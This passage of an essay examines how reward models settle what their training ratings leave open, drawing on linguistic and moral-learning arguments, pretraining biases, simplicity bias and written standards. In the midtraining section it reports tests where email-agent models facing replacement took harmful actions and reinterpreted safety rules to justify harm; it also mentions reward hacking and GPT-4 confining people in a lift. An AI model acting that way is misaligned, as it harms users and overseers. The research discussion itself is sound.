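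Christiansen and Chater contrast language with physics, where falling objects behave the same way whatever learners expect. Parts of the intended standard are like physics, since a dangerous dose of medicine is dangerous even if every reward model gives a high score to the answer recommending it. Other parts, such as how long an explanation should be, depend on people's tastes. But those tastes weren't shaped by earlier generations of networks with the same biases, in the way that language was shaped by earlier generations of learners, so there is no similar reason to expect a network's first guess to be right. Readers might grow used to the way chatbots write, which could make a reward model's bias toward long answers partly self-fulfilling, but this couldn't happen with an error about a dose.

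### The same argument about morality

Judging conduct is more like judging answers than grammar is, and philosophers and psychologists have already applied the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument to it. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) ask how a child acquires a "moral grammar" if her experience is impoverished compared with the judgements she makes. John Mikhail defends the argument in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008), a reply to Chandra Sripada, who he thinks underestimates what children learn. Mikhail argues that even young children's moral judgements resemble a developed legal code, with abstract ideas about crime, contracts and responsibility for harm, rather than a list of simple commands like "share your toys" that parents could teach directly. He finds no known process of teaching or imitation that could explain this, and concludes that the knowledge may be innate.

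The best-known examples are trolley problems. Most people think it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but not to push someone in front of it to save the five. *Universal moral grammar* explains such judgements by two legal rules that people follow but cannot state. One forbids intentional battery. The other, the principle of double effect, sometimes permits harm as a side effect of doing good, but not the same harm as a means to it. The article describes the overall evidence for an innate moral faculty as modest.

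To apply these rules, people must first work out what someone intended, which they can't observe. In *Presumed Innocent*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) propose that when an action has several notable effects, people rely on tacit assumptions about intentions to do this. A learner's prior may therefore affect what counts as evidence, as well as which rule the evidence supports.

In the main reply, *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues accept that people draw subtle moral distinctions but explain them by ordinary statistical reasoning. Many rules forbid doing something but not letting it happen. A child told not to break promises could take this as a ban on breaking their own promises or as a duty to minimise all promise-breaking, including other people's, and every example of the narrow rule also fits the broad one.

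Nichols and colleagues appeal to the size principle, by which the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples is the most probable. Lasnik and Lidz's learner used the same reasoning to favour a narrow grammar over a broad one. If the broad moral rule were correct, a child should sometimes hear that a person did wrong by letting something happen. May (2023) writes in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules* that recorded conversations suggest adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or shouldn't do.

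The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes the experiments. Participants saw examples in which someone broke an unfamiliar rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome, and then judged new cases. They counted other actions with similar outcomes as violations, but counted failures to prevent the outcome only if the examples had included such failures. A single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome was enough for participants to apply the rule only to actions.

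Under the size principle, one example is very little evidence for a narrow rule, so the participants probably arrived with a bias towards narrow rules. A nativist could say this bias was innate. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, tested whether people could instead have learned it from other rules. They taught participants either three rules against causing an outcome or three rules against allowing one, then introduced a new rule. Participants taught the second kind were more likely to interpret the new rule as that kind too. In a second study, three such rules had more effect than one. In a third, participants who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents too.

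Ayars and Nichols use the term "overhypothesis" for such a belief about what rules are generally like. Their experiments show that adults can change an overhypothesis quickly, which makes it plausible that children could acquire one but doesn't show that they do. The finding is also relevant to the iterated argument, because it shows one way a learner can get a helpful bias about a new rule from evidence about different rules.

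Of the two parts of this reply, overhypotheses apply much better to reward models than the size principle does. A network could learn general expectations about human standards in pretraining and use them when learning from the ratings. Under the size principle, missing examples count as evidence, but 3,000-word answers may be missing from the ratings only because no chatbot had written any.

People also have expectations about cases no rule covers. In the experiments in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), participants who learned only prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, while those who learned only permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. Those who learned one of each tended to assume that other actions were allowed, but less so if an action could cause harm. This bias settles cases the rules leave open and responds to evidence, and a reward model's bias would have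 to do both. Whether the human bias ranks the right standard first depends on which standard the teacher had in mind.

*Learning social rules* objects that learning a rule is different from understanding its purpose. Someone who has only matched the examples can't recognise a loophole, because that requires seeing what the law is for. A reward model that exploits a gap in its ratings has likewise only matched the examples. *What do moral rules mean?* proposes that people routinely apply rules such as "No walking on the grass" to unfamiliar cases by considering the reasons behind them. If a reward model's prior led it to infer that longer answers won because they covered more of the question, it would have a reason to mark down 3,000 words of padding.

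May raises a further difficulty for Nichols's theory, and the difficulty also applies to ratings. A child's evidence is mostly what her parents or society consider a violation, and they can be wrong. May doubts that statistical learning explains why many Americans came to accept gay relationships. He suggests that they already loved someone who turned out to be gay and noticed that their attitudes were inconsistent. A reward model also needs a way to depart from its raters when they are mistaken, and a bias that ratings simply override would not provide one.

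### What human text could supply

Pretraining is the most obvious possible source of a match between a reward model's bias and human standards. On an optimistic view, text written by people conveys their standards. For centuries, readers have written about why long-winded, overconfident answers annoy them. If the network has learned these standards, training on ratings only has to select the intended one from those the network can already represent.

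That could be much easier. Picking one standard out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, or 28 ratings at 0.36 bits each, if every rating helps to tell the standards apart.

*Figuring out what Alice wants* gives a related reason for optimism. It starts from a proof that nobody can deduce what a possibly irrational person wants from behaviour alone, even by favouring simple explanations. If Alice calls Bob's bet at poker, she may want money and expect to win, or want Bob and expect to lose. People still interpret each other fairly well because they share many assumptions about how people behave. The post suggests extracting those assumptions and giving them to an AI system. Pretraining may already capture some of them, since novels, advice columns and court reports contain examples of people interpreting one another.

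A commenter on the post objects that these assumptions are just as hard to identify as the preferences they are supposed to reveal. The reply is that this is true, but neither problem is insoluble. Pretraining has the same difficulty, because a network could represent the right assumptions without using them when it scores answers.

The more serious objection is that human text carries many other standards. It includes propaganda, school essays padded to reach a word count, and advertisements, where confidence is rewarded. Much of it also records what people chose to write rather than what readers found valuable. The 1,000 standards may include that of a careful editor and that of an examiner who is impressed by length. If these two standards rank every rated pair the same way, the ratings fit both equally well. The outcome then depends on which one the network is biased towards, and pretraining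 can make the better standard available without biasing the network towards it.

Developers can also create a match by training many reward models, testing them and keeping the ones that do best, which loosely resembles the way hard-to-learn forms drop out of a language. This can favour networks with helpful biases even if nobody knows what those biases are, but only for the kinds of answer that the tests cover. Alternatively, developers can change the standard to suit the learner, for instance by replacing "give a wise answer" with a list of points that a model can learn to check. This improves the match, but a model that scores well on the list may still miss what the developer meant by wisdom.

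## The biases reward models actually bring to the ratings

Researchers can find out which standards pretraining leads a reward model to favour by testing it on answers whose scores its training ratings don't determine. They can also compare reward models trained on the same ratings but built from different language models.

### One-word answers

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) did both, using a 2025 method called exhaustive token search. The researchers choose a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", have the reward model score every token (word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer, and rank the results. The ranking covers every possible one-token answer, whereas a search among longer answers, which are too numerous to score in full, might miss the ones the model rates highest.

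The 2025 work compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same ratings, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom".

To measure the difference, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words by two broad concerns. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", are about achieving one's own goals, while communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", are about ties with other people. The researchers gave each of ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To save computing time, they scored only the dictionary's nouns in this comparison.

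On the question about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the question about the worst thing. A model that merely gave high scores to familiar words would have ranked them the same way for both questions. The two groups differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a moderate amount.

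The difference is also one of degree, since both groups of models put love and friendship near the top. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The results were less clear with a second dictionary, of moral terms. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went the same way when the question asked for the worst thing, so they may partly reflect a bias towards the words themselves.

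Christian and colleagues then found the difference between agency and communion in the language models that the reward models came from. It appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave to the words, both before and after training in following instructions. They also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward. The standard formula for reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, so the reward can be calculated from the probabilities before and after. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it q, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is β log(q/p), plus a constant.

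This ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write. If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a billion, q is 1,000 times p, but nobody would notice the difference in practice. So the researchers weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) × log(q/p)

For the "greatest thing ever" question, they compared small versions of the two models on the 85,517 tokens in both vocabularies. "Freedom" came first and "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

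### How many ratings it takes to override the bias

The ten reward models differed in size, training data and base model, which is the language model each one started from. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same ratings and settings for both. They used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from one public collection and 77,000 from another. This time they scored the whole vocabulary, and they repeated the test after every 1,000 training steps.

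With the 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant without closing. The Llama-based model raised its scores for words like "marriages" and "families" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision", while the Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered it for "neighbors". Across the finished models, the gap was smaller for those trained on more ratings, and it had largely disappeared at around 100,000 pairs, more than twice the size of Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference.

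Two other comparisons showed more persistent differences. Reward models based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones did. Their gap with the others remained after training on 106,000 pairs, and it seemed to widen slightly during training on the 77,000 pairs. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. But that team's method is designed to preserve the network's ability to write text, so it may have preserved the inherited bias too.

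Ratings can therefore override this bias in some cases, but nobody can yet predict how many ratings that will take. The total probably matters less than the number of rated pairs that involve something like a choice between independence and closeness, and few ordinary pairs would.

The experiment is good evidence that reward models have a prior, that it comes from pretraining, and that it can persist after training on a typical set of ratings. It isn't evidence that the prior leads them to the wrong standard, because "What is the greatest thing ever?" has no agreed answer. For the same reason, a gap of zero between two models would show that they agree with each other, but not that they agree with the raters. Of the requirements for a bias that settles what the ratings leave open, these results bear on its strength and on whether ratings can override it, but not on whether it ranks the intended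 standard first.

The results have other limits. They cover only two dimensions of value, though pretraining could affect many. The answers are one word long, although the 2025 work found similar patterns in longer answers. In the controlled runs, the researchers used models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters and trained only a small set of added weights. Training all the weights might have moved the models further.

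Even so, the difference between Llama and Gemma is systematic, so a developer who chooses a base model is also choosing a prior, usually without knowing what it contains. In the experiment where reward models from five pretrainings disagreed, by contrast, the pretrainings differed only by chance, so a developer could not have known in advance which way each model would lean.

### Values against surface features

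Testing the simplicity premise requires examples that fit both a simple rule and a subtler, correct one, and then a case where the two rules give different answers.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) designed such a test in *Deep Value Benchmark*. In their example, someone always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and all of these doctors practise family medicine. An assistant that has seen these choices could conclude that the person values making informed decisions, or that the person likes family doctors. The next choice could be between a specialist who explains things well and a family doctor who doesn't.

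In the benchmark, the researchers show a language model 5, 20 or 40 choices that one user made between two AI tools. The preferred tool always has the same value, such as avoiding harm, and the same surface feature, such as formal language, while the other tool has a different value and the opposite feature. The researchers then swap the features and ask the model which tool the user would choose. The benchmark uses 11 values, including justice, loyalty to promises and tradition, and 20 surface features that people had judged to be shallow and neutral.

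Nine language models from 2024 and 2025 followed the underlying value in 30% of about 105,000 trials, where guessing would give 50%. Every model scored below chance, averaging between 23% and 40%. The models did no better with 40 examples than with five, which makes sense because all the examples fit both rules. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average to 33%. Having them reason in words first lowered the average to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

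These results support the simplicity premise if the value is the correct rule. Ashkinaze and colleagues chose it as correct, but the examples fit both rules equally well, and the researchers acknowledge that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. A person who has picked the formal tool 40 times may simply like formality. Human participants could tell which tool had which value, but the researchers never asked them the question with the features swapped, so nobody knows whether people would score much higher than 30%.

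The models also read the examples in a prompt, whereas a reward model's weights change as it trains on ratings. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran a test that comes closer. They took answers that already had scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, and generated the preferences themselves from a known standard:

value = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following

They trained reward models on sets of pairs in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees. Then they tested each model on new pairs of the same kind, and on pairs in which the two qualities tended to go in opposite directions:

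| Correlation in the training pairs | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the correlation reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation lowered the models' accuracy on reversed pairs by almost 7 points. It made little difference on familiar kinds of pairs, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. Even models trained without any correlation did worse on reversed pairs, probably because opposing differences in the two qualities partly cancel out, leaving a smaller difference in overall value. The correlation is 0.63 in the full data set that the pairs came from, so the third row is close to what a developer would get without doing anything unusual.

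Unlike the language models in the Deep Value Benchmark, these reward models stayed above chance. But their training data still included some deciding pairs, and truthfulness is hardly a surface feature. The experiment shows that reward models confuse qualities that go together in the ratings, but not that they favour the simpler one.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, tested reward models on features further from the intended standard. They trained models to tell which of two answers followed an instruction better, then tested them on 69 shifts to unfamiliar material. A model trained only on Python programming problems was right on about 84% of questions about American history. The researchers also tried pairs designed to separate following instructions from sounding like a typical person on the internet. In a simplified version of one, the task is to name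 an animal that barks without using capitals, even though the prompt mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Models trained on standard instructions often scored the disobedient answer higher.

Larger models did better on the ordinary shifts but not on the specially designed ones. The models date from 2023, and the labels came mostly from how the researchers had built the pairs rather than from human raters. Still, these trained reward models had learned a rule other than the intended one, and it worked well until they were tested on cases where the two rules gave different answers.

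### Why training favours simple rules

Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) defines it as favouring simpler hypotheses even when more complex, and possibly more robust, ones fit the data equally well. The bias is often useful because it helps keep large networks from memorising noise.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment that shows how far the bias can go. Harshay Shah and colleagues trained many kinds of network to distinguish two classes of images. Each image in one class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and each image in the other combined a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. All the networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing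 the photograph didn't change their answers. Making the networks larger or combining several of them didn't help.

Reward models' biases come partly from how training adjusts weights. Each step makes the largest changes to the weights that reduce the penalty fastest, and those belong to features the network already represents strongly. Once such a feature fits the data, further training does little to teach the network harder ones.

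In the accuracy-and-length example, the ratings required a score gap of 2. With length represented twice as strongly as accuracy, a model with one layer of weights gets 0.4 of that gap from accuracy and 1.6 from length. Now put two layers in a row, so that a feature's total weight is the product of two smaller weights. Each of these grows at a rate proportional to the other, so a feature that gets ahead grows faster still. If both total weights start at 0.001, then whenever the weight on accuracy has multiplied by some number z, the weight on length has multiplied by z². Training stops when

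0.001z + 2 × 0.001z² = 2

This gives a z of about 31. Accuracy contributes 0.03 to the gap and length contributes 1.97. The model's predicted probability that people will choose a short, accurate answer over a long, inaccurate one falls from 23% with one layer to 13% with two. Real networks have dozens of layers that interact in more complicated ways, but the example shows how a modest initial advantage for one feature can lead a model to rely on it almost completely.

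Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the same tendency in terms of compression. They suppose that a network behaves as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training data:

total length = L + N × D

L is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's mistaken predictions cost. A simple rule has a small L, and a more accurate rule has a small D. The more accurate rule gives the shorter total only when

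N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

One test of the theory used images of handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the label. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to the digit's shape at roughly the amount of data the theory predicted.

In the earlier example of 50,000 ordinary pairs and 100 deciding pairs, raters chose the accurate answer in 88% of the deciding pairs. A model that used only length would give that choice a probability of 12%. Under the formula, using length instead of accuracy adds about 2.2 bits for each deciding pair, or about 220 bits in all. A learner of this kind would therefore switch from length to accuracy only if describing accuracy took no more than about 220 extra bits. Without deciding pairs, both rules would have the same D, so the learner would never switch.

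The theory also predicts that with still more data, a learner may move from the right rule to a more complicated one that predicts the training data even better but fails elsewhere. In the digit images, the complicated rule used watermarks specific to each source of images. A reward model with enough ratings might similarly learn to recognise which supplier's raters had judged a prompt, and to imitate their habits.

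*Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work showing that transformers, the kind of network most reward models use, have such an extreme simplicity bias that they fail to learn the correct rule from some specially constructed noisy data sets.

### Pretraining changes what counts as simple

A rule is simple for a network if the network can compute it easily from what it already represents, which depends on pretraining. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) shows this with a test taken almost directly from the argument about grammar. The researchers trained the language model RoBERTa to classify sentences, using labels that fitted both a grammatical rule and a rule about the sentence's surface form. They then tested it on sentences where the two rules gave different labels.

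Versions of the model with little pretraining followed the surface rule. They could represent the grammatical features, and used them when only the grammatical rule fit the labels, but they didn't favour them. With more pretraining, the models needed fewer examples that distinguished the two rules before they adopted the grammatical one, and the fully pretrained version needed few or none. In this case, a learned prior favoured the grammatical rule, as linguists think a child's prior does.

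Predicting the next word depends on grammar in almost every sentence, so pretraining makes grammatical features very easy for a reward model to use. Pretraining may not do the same for human standards, because predicting the next word depends much less often on what readers find valuable.

Clymer and colleagues found a hint of what pretraining makes easy to learn instead. They compared their reward models with a crude rule that always picks the answer that is more predictable to the original language model. The reward models' choices matched the rule's on 70% of the test pairs, but matched the correct label on only 66%. This is puzzling because the layer that produces the score starts out random, with no initial bias towards predictable answers. Clymer and colleagues suggest, on evidence they call weak, that pretraining makes common features, such as an agreeable tone, more prominent, so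 reward models learn those first when trained on the ratings.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar bias at the next stage of training. If that is right, both the reward model and the chatbot trained against it will tend to favour the features that are easiest to extract.

Some surface biases, though, come from the ratings rather than the learner. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several of them to features that differed between the preferred and rejected answers in reward models' training data. The researchers then added pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was rejected. This reduced the mismatch between the models and human judgements by an average of 6.9%, but most of the mismatch remained.

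### Supplying a bias on purpose

Developers can change the prior that a reward model gets from pretraining, for example by altering the network's design. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models to score answers for either helpfulness or harmlessness, and specified which standard to apply. In the training data, raters who judged helpfulness had mostly written ordinary requests, and raters who judged harmlessness had mostly written provocative ones. One design gave each standard its own scoring layer, and another also penalised the network for keeping information that revealed which standard was in use. When the training data included a few examples that paired a standard with the other kind of prompt, both designs improved the models' judgements on such pairings. Without any of those examples, every design scored just under 55% on them.

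Another way is to train the network on different documents before its final training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model on the same chats about cheese, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that explained such preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The chats fitted both explanations, but afterwards the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and economics.

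The same method also worked on a more serious problem. In tests where a model working as an email agent learns it may be replaced, the documents and training chats together cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for another. Neither the documents nor the chats came close to this alone. Models sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify harm, and documents that explained the reasons for the rules reduced this more than documents that added detailed subrules.

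OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is less encouraging. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well, and another on a similar set about systems that behaved badly. The two models differed as expected on questions close to the documents, but after further training in reasoning, they behaved much the same in realistic chats and as agents. The documents were mostly stories and reports about fictional AI systems rather than explanations of a standard, which may be why they had less effect. Neither group tried the method on a reward model, but developers could, since they build reward models from language models.

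### Giving the reward model the standard in words

The most direct approach is to give the reward model a written standard along with each answer. *RewardAnything* (2025) does this by replacing the score r(x, y) with r(P, x, y), where x is the prompt, y is the answer and P is a written principle. A developer who wants shorter answers can then change P without collecting new ratings.

A scoring rubric divides the standard into smaller questions. *RLBFF* (2025) trains reward models on yes-or-no judgements about specific principles, such as whether an answer is clear. Its data contain about 33,000 such judgements, covering 1,414 principles. Naming the principle makes each label more informative, because a label showing that an answer lost for being repetitive gives no evidence that its length was the problem.

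Written reasons can do something similar. In simulated robot tasks, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* compared ordinary reward models with one that also used raters' reasons, as the number of comparisons grew from 200 to 2,000. The model that used reasons kept improving, while the ordinary models improved slightly and then stopped because the additional comparisons reinforced the same misleading features.

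Some reward models write out their own principles and reasoning before they give a score. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek tested whether this helps. Principles the models wrote for themselves hardly improved their accuracy. Then the researchers had GPT-4o write principles and kept only those that led to the correct verdict. With these, one model's accuracy on difficult chat questions rose from 64.0% to 68.0%, and another's from 75.9% to 77.8%.

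The filtering explains much of this. Someone has to know the correct verdict to tell which principles lead to it, so the filtered principles contain information from an answer key. A model that writes its own principles draws on the same prior it would use without them. Putting that prior into words can make it easier for people to check, but adds no information about what the developer wants. The Deep Value Benchmark similarly found that an instruction to follow the user's underlying value had little effect when it didn't say which value that was.

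### What the words leave open

A written standard can settle many cases that ratings leave open. The rule "Prefer the accurate answer even if it is shorter" would separate accuracy from length without any rated pair that distinguishes the two, as long as the model can recognise accuracy. But someone or something still has to apply the standard to each case.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues give an example using the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift during a deadly epidemic, and that a couple who seemed not to know about the lockdown wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to protect them, but later released them, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good.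 The rule stayed the same, but it included no guidance on how to weigh one harm against another.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how much such differences of interpretation matter. They gave three leading language models the full text of OpenAI's published rules for its chatbots and asked whether particular answers complied. Any two of the models agreed about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same words. Human raters agree about as often when they compare answers, though that is a different task, and Zhang and colleagues had designed their scenarios to make principles conflict.

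The result can depend heavily on who is judging. In the scenarios where five OpenAI models gave the most varied answers, a majority of the judges found fault with all five answers 9.7% of the time. If an objection from any one judge was enough, the figure was 49.4%.

Tests of reward models that follow principles can easily miss this problem. The benchmark in *RLBFF* includes only judgements on which all three human raters agreed. Requiring agreement is a sensible way to remove mistakes, but it also removes the cases where a principle is hard to interpret.

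He et al. borrow two remedies from courts, which have faced the same difficulty for centuries. The first is to rewrite rules that judges read differently. The second is to tell judges how to interpret a rule, for example by sticking to its wording or by considering its purpose. Both remedies made a panel of language models significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations.

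Judges can become more consistent and still miss the intended reading. If all of them take "minimise harm" to cover only physical injury, they will agree with each other and overlook a cruel answer. A developer who notices this can add that harm includes distress, just as one who notices a bias towards length can add pairs in which the shorter answer wins. One written sentence can replace many ratings, and people can read it and argue about it. But for cases nobody has thought of, the verdict still depends on how the model learned to read the words in pretraining.
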